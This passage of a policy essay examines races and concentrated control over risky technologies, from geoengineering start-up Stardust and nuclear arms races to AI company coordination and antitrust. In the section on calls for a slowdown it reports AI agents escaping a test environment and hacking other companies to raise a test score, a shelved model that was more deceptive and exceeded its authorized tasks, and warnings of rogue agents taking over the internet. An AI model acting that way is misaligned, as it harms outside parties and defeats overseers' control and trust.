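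Patents also encourage secrecy, because in most countries an inventor who publishes too early loses the right to a patent. For more than two years Stardust did not reveal what its particles were made of, and scientists had to sign nondisclosure agreements to study them. Keith and Visioni, who have researched solar geoengineering for decades, strongly disputed some of the claims by companies in the field. They objected, for example, that sunlight in the stratosphere is energetic enough to break up substances that are inert at ground level.

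Early in 2025 Stardust hired the law firm Holland & Knight to lobby Congress. The firm did not disclose the work until that November and blamed "a clerical error", according to Politico's *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months*. Stardust may be lobbying for clear rules rather than weaker ones. Just Security notes that Stardust, like many start-ups, wants regulatory certainty. Clear rules would help a company whose customers are governments, but Stardust also has an interest in what those rules permit.

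Gernot Wagner, a climate economist at Columbia University, warns in Temple's *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet* that venture capital could "drive the timelines" even if Stardust's founders are willing to wait. So far the company's timetable has slipped. It planned to begin tests in April 2026 aboard an aircraft flying 18 kilometres up, which would suck in air from the stratosphere and mix it with particles without releasing any. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, an online register of such tests, cites later reporting that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests. The cooling demonstration it once proposed for 2027 now looks very unlikely.

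The register also describes earlier activity at low altitude. In its 2023 presentation, Stardust told investors that it had carried out outdoor experiments with "test particles". When SRM360 asked about them, the company said they were checks of measuring equipment, using materials such as the white smoke from air shows, and did not count as geoengineering experiments. A company in Stardust's position has a reason to describe the same flights differently to investors, who want to hear about progress, and to the public, which wants to hear that nothing has happened yet.

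### Rules and disclosures in 2026

In April 2026 Stardust published a 14-page paper on safety and a voluntary code of conduct. It proposed that researchers use materials that are safe for people and the environment, design systems that they can scale up or down, and develop precise ways to monitor the results. Hiar (2026) reports in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* that the company would allow the use of its technology only if a national government judged it safe and necessary.

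Outside experts had few objections to the principles themselves. Marianna Linz, an atmospheric scientist at the nonprofit Reflective, said in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* that many of them were reasonable but that Stardust was violating them by keeping its research secret. Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations official, wanted to know how the company would put them into practice, especially how its patents would serve the public. He said Stardust's endorsement of his 2024 report about the company would be meaningless unless the company acted on it.

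Stardust answered part of this criticism six weeks later by publishing six papers and naming its material. The particles are half a micron wide and consist of amorphous silica, which is not known to harm people at low doses. A second version has a core of calcium carbonate and would block sunlight more effectively. University researchers helped write most of the papers, but the one arguing for the second version lists only Stardust's own laboratory as its author, according to *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle*.

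The disclosure lets other scientists check the company's claims for the first time. It did not satisfy Shuchi Talati, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering. She told Hiar that a company cannot write its own definition of safety and then certify that it has met it. Her group had already complained, in *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM*, that the principles came after years of work largely out of public view.

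*Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026), co-written by Stardust's co-founder Amyad Spector, argues that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools that any decision would require. That may well be true, but using the particles this way would also give Stardust something to sell before any government had decided to cool the planet.

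### The case for a private company

Yedvab argues that governments will need a safe option if warming gets much worse, and that they can't decide sensibly about a technology that exists only in theory. The strongest support for this argument is the weakness of the public alternative to private development. According to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), hundreds of researchers signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of the field. In 2012 British researchers cancelled a publicly funded test that would have sprayed water from a balloon, partly because people connected with the project had applied for a patent. In 2024 Harvard University abandoned a small balloon experiment after years of opposition.

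Legal Planet finds it ironic that campaigners were most effective at stopping the research that was easiest to hold to account. With public programmes short of money, private funders began to support the work. Most were philanthropists who behaved responsibly, but companies followed. The argument is weaker than it was a few years ago, because Britain's research agency ARIA has committed about £57 million to the subject, roughly as much as Stardust has raised.

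Legal Planet objects to Stardust going ahead before any public body has decided what the goal should be or how to weigh the risks. It compares Stardust to a drug company that runs its own clinical trials and also decides what trials are for. It would accept private companies supplying the particles, much as they build and repair highways, if legitimate public bodies had first decided to cool the planet.

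Stardust's promise to wait for governments is a real restraint. Another start-up, Make Sunsets, made no such promise and already sells "cooling credits" for releasing balloons that each carry about a kilogram of sulphur dioxide, far too little to affect the climate. How much the promise restrains Stardust depends on which governments have to agree. Meyer (2025) describes a pledge to wait for "global governments", but the version in Hiar's April report requires only a national government. If one willing customer is enough, the most optimistic government could decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

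A government might also want the technology for reasons other than the climate. Lazard (2026) observes in *Planetary Power* that states as well as companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. Selling only to states would therefore not ensure that the buyers were cautious. Large states could still block a sale to someone else. Erin Sikorsky, a former US intelligence official, told Hiar that the United States or China could stop a deployment if it wanted to.

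### Depending on a private supplier

USEC inherited a public duty after two governments had decided that Russia should destroy 500 tonnes of weapons uranium. The company's pursuit of profit affected how fast this happened and on what terms, and anyone could see how far behind deliveries were by comparing them with the contract. Stardust, by contrast, is developing a capability that no public body has asked for, and its pursuit of profit can influence whether governments come to want it. There is no contract to compare its work with, and much of the evidence about its particles comes from the company.

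If a government bought from Stardust, it could be in the position the United States was in when USEC asked for $200 million, but with more at stake. Russia's uranium could stay in storage for a few months while officials argued about the price, but if the spraying stopped suddenly, much of the warming it had offset would return within a few years. A supplier that threatened to withdraw could therefore demand a great deal.

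Sulphur would limit that power, because anyone can use it and scientists already know a lot about it. A government that had paid for public research on sulphur, and had aircraft able to spread it, could change suppliers or refuse to buy at all. American officials never prepared an equivalent replacement plan for USEC. A government would need to have one ready before it signed the first contract.

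## Commercial races and arms races

Most holders of technologies that could cause catastrophe have had serious rivals, although USEC was the only American agent for Russia's weapons uranium and Stardust has few competitors. A holder with rivals may take a risk it would rather avoid, because it expects someone else to take the same risk and reach the goal first.

### A race in which precautions cost time

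*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, although the model fits any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever finishes first. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, with probability s that the technology works and probability 1 − s that it causes a disaster.

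A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's hostility toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two fully hostile teams are racing with µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.9, so the team gains 0.009. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, success is now one percentage point less likely, so it loses 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team makes the cut, and the other team reasons the same way. They stop cutting only at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster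 has then risen from 10% to 50%, and each team still has a 50% chance of winning.

With n teams, the teams stop cutting safety at s = µ/(en), or keep complete safety if that number is above 1. The table shows the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
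|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Less hostility always reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and encouraging teams to merge, an idea that has reappeared in proposals for a single Western AI project.

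In the model, surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's level of precaution depends on the size of its lead. A runner-up who is behind by 0.1 can overtake only by taking 0.1 less precaution than the leader. If the teams are fully hostile, the leader can prevent this only by lowering its own precaution to 0.1, where the runner-up would have to abandon precaution altogether to catch up. The danger is therefore greatest when two rivals are closely matched and know each other's capabilities.

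*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were losing a simplified race tended to choose the unsafe option. The result came from exploratory analysis, and the players risked only their own payoffs, so it is weak evidence about how people act when they endanger others.

### What it costs to come second

For a company, e can be close to 1 even without hostility toward its rivals. If a rival's win bankrupts the firm, its shareholders lose their whole investment, and a disaster could not take more of it. The limit on a firm's losses that weakens the threat of lawsuits also makes defeat look as bad as catastrophe financially, though the firm's employees would see a large difference between the two. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to firms that commit in advance to giving away much of any enormous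 profit, which would make winning less valuable.

A government is more hostile to some rivals than to others, so the Soviet Union had much more to fear from an American bomb than Britain did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if they thought falling behind was unacceptable. It also predicts that a race between the United States and China would take time and money from safety research and make cooperation on safety harder.

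In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much commercial rivalry speeds up AI development. Gan models three AI companies going through a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower leaves more time to learn how to make the systems safe. Each company weighs how much another month of delay would reduce the danger against what the company would lose by waiting.

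If the three companies acted together to maximize their joint profits, they would wait another month whenever doing so lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company racing for itself would wait only for a reduction of at least 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this threshold, ignoring the other two companies' losses accounts for 0.5, and the prize for commercial leadership accounts for the remaining 7.5.

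In the main calculation, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit, they would take 69 months with a 6% chance. Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the speed limit, but only 69% if the starting risk is 25%. Both percentages are lower if each company already counts the whole hazard it creates before the prize is removed. The prize's large role partly results from how Gan set up the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed.

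Gan also calculates that if one company alone slowed to the coordinated pace, its two rivals would cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that a common limit would bring. The world would still benefit greatly from an 18-point cut, but by Gan's formula, the company's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

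### How states raced

The race for the first atomic bomb resembles Armstrong's model. The United States and Britain began work because they feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944, American investigators in France found papers showing that Germany had no serious bomb project. The work at Los Alamos continued because by then the project had other purposes, including the war with Japan. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience.

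Five years later the United States considered staying out of the next race. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing a hydrogen bomb. President Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, was told that they could, and approved the work in January 1950. The United States carried out its first test in November 1952. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a weapon that drew part of its power from fusion.

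After that, the race had no set end. The United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960, when the Soviet Union had about 1,600. American politicians still worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. Mistaken beliefs made this race worse. Armstrong and colleagues compare competitors who have accurate information with competitors who know they lack it, so their warning that information can make a race more dangerous doesn't cover a government that wrongly believes it is losing.

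The build-up continued even after American officials learned that the missile gap did not exist. The American arsenal peaked at about 31,000 weapons in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986, although neither government had shareholders pressing it to expand. A few hundred weapons would have been enough to devastate either country. The rest added little security, and each one increased the risk of an accident.

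### Which race is harder to leave?

A frontier AI company that stops competing can expect investors to withdraw and its best researchers to join a rival. This pressure is strong enough to affect how executives want to finance their companies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Still, companies often abandon products and go out of business, and their owners and staff move on to other things.

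A government that drops out of an arms race may fear conquest, which is worse than the bankruptcy a company might face. Governments that have stopped alone usually had another source of safety. South Africa dismantled its six bombs once it felt less threatened, and President Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons, and the United States suffered no defeat as a result, but a government without a nuclear deterrent might have found the same decision much harder.

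States do have a better way than companies to leave a race together, because they can sign a treaty without risking an antitrust suit. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Through inspections, a government can learn whether its rival is keeping its promises, which can make it safe for the government to keep its own. This is different from the kind of information that is dangerous in Armstrong's model.

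Treaties work best on things that inspectors can count. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could see, so both sides put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and failed to stop the Soviet programme. Treaties also end, as New START, the last one limiting the American and Russian arsenals, did in February 2026.

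No world government exists to force rival states to stop, but a national government could order all the companies in its country to slow down at once. If it does not, the companies may want to agree among themselves to slow down, though antitrust law is an obstacle to such agreements.

### The calls for a slowdown

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

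A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among the signatories, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, and did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

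The chief executives went further on September 12, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the companies needed to pace the development of their models. He warned that rogue agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Altman, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had publicly agreed. OpenAI was soon working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

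Amodei accepted that the race between states limits how far the companies can slow down. He wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security. Judging by Gan's figures, such a limit could leave the risk of catastrophe much higher. If the three companies could delay by no more than 12 months, the best common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, compared with the 6% they could reach without a deadline.

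David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their proposal was just a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The dare is a fair test of sincerity, but it is a poor way to tell whether coordination is necessary, because a company that wanted everyone to slow down could still refuse to go first, for the reasons in Gan's model.

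### The antitrust suit

Six days after the executives' statements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that an agreement to improve AI more slowly than competition would require makes their subscriptions less valuable.

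The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but they object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They cite the employees' letter as a sign that the coordination began in July. Its signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements.

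The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Competitors do not break the law merely by announcing similar conclusions, even on the same afternoon. If a court did find an agreement, safety might be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Court replied that nobody can defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. Defending an agreement to slow AI on the grounds that racing is dangerous looks a lot like the argument the Court rejected.

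Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause. In a September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

### What the antitrust experts advised

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about this in November. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted regulators to explain what the law already allows. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He describes several existing routes, which offer different amounts of legal protection and official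 oversight.

Courts judge many joint research projects and technical standards by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen would probably be allowed under that approach. An agreement on how fast to improve the product, the kind that matters most in Gan's model, is much legally riskier. Companies also lack official guidance on which agreements are legal. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration, and regulators began asking for advice on new ones only in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

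Officials suspected the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and for antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By then the companies were asking for more than Amodei's narrow waiver, or at least officials thought they were. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

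The suspicion has some merit. A rule that slows every company equally keeps today's leaders ahead, and companies that meet to discuss research speed could easily discuss prices too. But these are reasons for the government to set the limit itself, which would also remove the antitrust problem. Amodei later proposed a law of his own.

The government chose a voluntary arrangement instead. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

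Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, if the accord led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies would respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If they also accepted a common speed limit, it would fall to 4%.

### Holding back alone

Companies sometimes hold back while their rivals carry on. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, and on September 28 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more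 deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

In Armstrong's model, precautions make a disaster less likely but always lower a team's chance of winning. But many customers want a safe product. A business that lets an AI agent read its email and spend its money will not want one that lies or exceeds its instructions, so fixing those faults could help a company win the commercial race. A reputation for carelessness could also bring stricter laws. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

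Customers would have noticed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. The commercial argument is much weaker for dangers to strangers. An accounting firm gains almost nothing if its AI refuses to help other users design a pathogen, and it may resent paying more for a model that took an extra year to test. Customers also can't reward caution about accidents that happen before a product reaches them, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during an internal test.

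Releases did not slow down much in the following weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as thezvi's blog noted in *AI #195*, only about a month after the planned launch of the model OpenAI had shelved. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month, which Help Net Security described in a headline as having "stronger bug hunting". OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases, and without them GPT-6.2 might have arrived sooner. But a company can withhold a faulty model for a month and still race to build the next one. Neither company has left the race, and the Chinese government would have seen little reason to slow down.

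## How many people must agree

Having several holders can be dangerous even without rivalry. Holders that want nothing for themselves still sometimes misjudge a risk, and the more holders there are, the more likely it is that at least one will.

People who complain that power over AI is too concentrated may mean that too few companies or states hold it, or that too few people inside each one must agree before it acts. Adding another company or state makes a reckless step more likely, while requiring another person's agreement makes one less likely.

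### Ten holders that can each act alone

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and sprays. This is the *unilateralist's curse*, and the paper's model shows how quickly it worsens as more actors hold the technology.

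Suppose that releasing some technology would be a mistake, and that each of N holders has a probability p of failing to see this. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten holders and a 5% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty holders it is 64%.

A harmful step can be taken even if none of the holders is selfish or biased. In the paper's model, each holder estimates the value of the step, and the estimates scatter evenly around the true value. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single holder has a 16% chance of thinking it positive, and with four holders the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The average estimate would be a good guide, but whether the step is taken depends on the highest one. Auctions have the same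 problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. A landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two to hunt, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

A holder that knows about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a sole holder should act whenever its estimate is above zero, but one of four holders should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The holders could also take a majority vote or defer to the law. National laws are only a partial remedy, because the country that is most optimistic about the technology will probably be the one to allow it.

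One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that such actions usually do more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little excess boldness helped them. The objection is also weaker for technologies that could cause extinction, because extinction can't be undone, whereas a society that wrongly suppresses a good idea can usually take it up later.

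Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. If ten parties must all agree to a worthwhile step and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, at least one will block it about 40% of the time. A safety treaty that every nuclear power must ratify faces this risk even if all of them mean well.

### Why a second signature may add little

Within a single company or state, requiring a second person's consent looks like a very effective safeguard. If two people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a disastrous step, the chance that both do is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

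But advisers to the same leader usually read the same reports and rely on the same experts. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the extra power. Requiring a second person to approve the test would not have caught the error if that person trusted the designers' calculation.

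The table compares two cases in which each person has a 5% chance of error. In one, the errors are independent. In the other, four of the five percentage points come from a mistake that everyone shares.

| Arrangement | Chance of a wrong step, independent errors | Chance of a wrong step, mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, one consent | 5% | 5% |
| One holder, two consents | 0.25% | 4.0% |
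| Ten holders, one consent each | 40% | 14% |
| Ten holders, two consents each | 2.5% | 4.1% |

If errors are independent, requiring a second consent within each of ten holders protects the world better than reducing the ten to one. When errors are shared, a second consent adds almost no protection, but the unilateralist's curse is also weaker, because ten holders who all make the same mistake are no more dangerous than one.

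### Could the first bomb ignite the atmosphere?

A handful of physicists working on the wartime bomb project judged its most extreme risk. In 1942 about eight of them were meeting at Berkeley when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could set the air on fire. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that might make more of them fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer was worried enough to cross the country to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theorists, worked through the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

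When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, which heats the surrounding nuclei and electrons. The hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away, so the calculation compares these two rates.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, the year after the first test. They made pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The "only disquieting feature" was that the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at the highest temperature, roughly 100 billion degrees, according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* Bethe (1946) put the air around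 a real bomb at about one million degrees, much cooler than the centre of the sun.

The physicists were right, although they would have liked more evidence. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates before the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured them in the early 1950s, without knowing why the government was interested, and found that nitrogen fuses less easily than the 1946 report had assumed.

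The best-known number in this story is probably fictitious. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). She added that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, can't see how anyone could have calculated this figure, since the physicists' argument doesn't yield a probability. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton must have made up the number "off the top of his head".

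Compton may never have stated this limit. Philip Ball notes in Nautilus that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of an interview took place. But Kent observes that Compton never corrected the article, though it made him seem to have risked everyone's life. There is no good evidence that anyone applied the limit before the test.

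If the limit was real, it was lenient. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Kent calculates that, to be consistent with the rules for radiation hazards, the risk could be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations are given no weight.

Several capable people had checked one another's work on ignition, but all of them belonged to the project. Ellsberg, who had planned for nuclear war before leaking the Pentagon Papers, later wrote that he knew of no evidence that they had told the president. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, controlled other safety decisions while working to a deadline. He had ordered the test for 16 July so that President Truman would know the result while negotiating with Stalin at Potsdam. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021),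 firing on schedule in that night's storm would have heavily contaminated the surrounding area. The team delayed the test to let the weather improve, but only by about an hour and a half.

An outsider can catch a mistake that insiders miss. In 1999 physicists reviewed whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, an American government laboratory, might create a kind of matter that would consume the earth. They had strong theoretical reasons to think it could not, and they also used the survival of the moon to put an upper limit on the risk. In their first version they wrote that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent, who had no part in the project, objected, and they withdrew the remark. By then the government had approved the collider, and Kent understands that it relied partly on the original version. He recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk before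 anyone proposes an experiment, and including experts who have no stake in it.

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. His own estimate is 90%. The physicists who developed the atomic bomb could use well-tested laws to show that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has comparable laws for AI, so a company's figure would depend heavily on who calculated it.

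### One person can order a nuclear launch

The U.S. president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). If missiles were on their way from Russia, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

This arrangement began as a way to limit what Truman's generals could do, according to *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* (Dumbacher). The July 1945 order to drop atomic bombs on Japan had gone out on the authority of the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff, and it directed the air force to drop more as soon as they were ready (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). Truman took control of the weapons that August, and a 1948 policy paper confirmed that the decision to use them belonged to the president.

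Bostrom and colleagues show that a group can avoid the unilateralist's curse by giving one member sole authority to decide for everyone, even if it chooses that member by height. Their objection to this rule is that nothing protects the group from that person's errors, and the same objection applies to giving a president sole authority.

Many people must still act to launch a missile, but few of them can stop it. America's land-based missiles are in squadrons of 50, each with five launch crews of two officers. Any two crews can launch the missiles by turning their keys, even if the other three refuse. If each crew had an independent 50% chance of refusing, a squadron would still launch 81% of the time. On a submarine, four officers reportedly have to take part, and if one refused, that might stop the launch from that boat but not from the others. The crews check whether an order is genuine,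 but they have no means of judging whether it is wise.

Senior officers have more room to object. They must refuse an illegal order, such as one to attack civilians out of all proportion to any military need. General Robert Kehler, who once commanded the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to order a strike, the right response would be to ask for more information. Senator Ed Markey has said that Americans should not have to trust the generals for this. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a modified order more often than to a refusal. Lawyers review prepared strike plans in advance, so officers have less reason to question an order to carry one out.

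Officials have twice tried to make a president's launch order subject to someone else's consent, which the law does not require. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told commanders to check any launch order with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him if an order came. He later told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Nobody knows whether either instruction would have stopped a determined president.

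The need for another person's consent may have mattered a great deal in October 1962, when American warships were dropping small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine's captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank who happened to be on board, persuaded him not to. Accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing. If the story is right, Arkhipov could disagree effectively because his position did not depend on the captain.

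The main drawback of requiring a second person's consent is delay. This is a serious problem when enemy missiles are in the air, although American submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate later. Delay matters little when the president is considering a first strike. Some members of Congress have proposed limits on first strikes, and 61% of Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, but Dumbacher doubts that the bills will pass.

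### Who can stop an AI company

A company's shareholders normally elect its board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. At some AI companies, the founders have kept so many votes that the other shareholders cannot remove them. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Google's parent company, so the remaining shareholders can outvote one founder only with the other founder's support.

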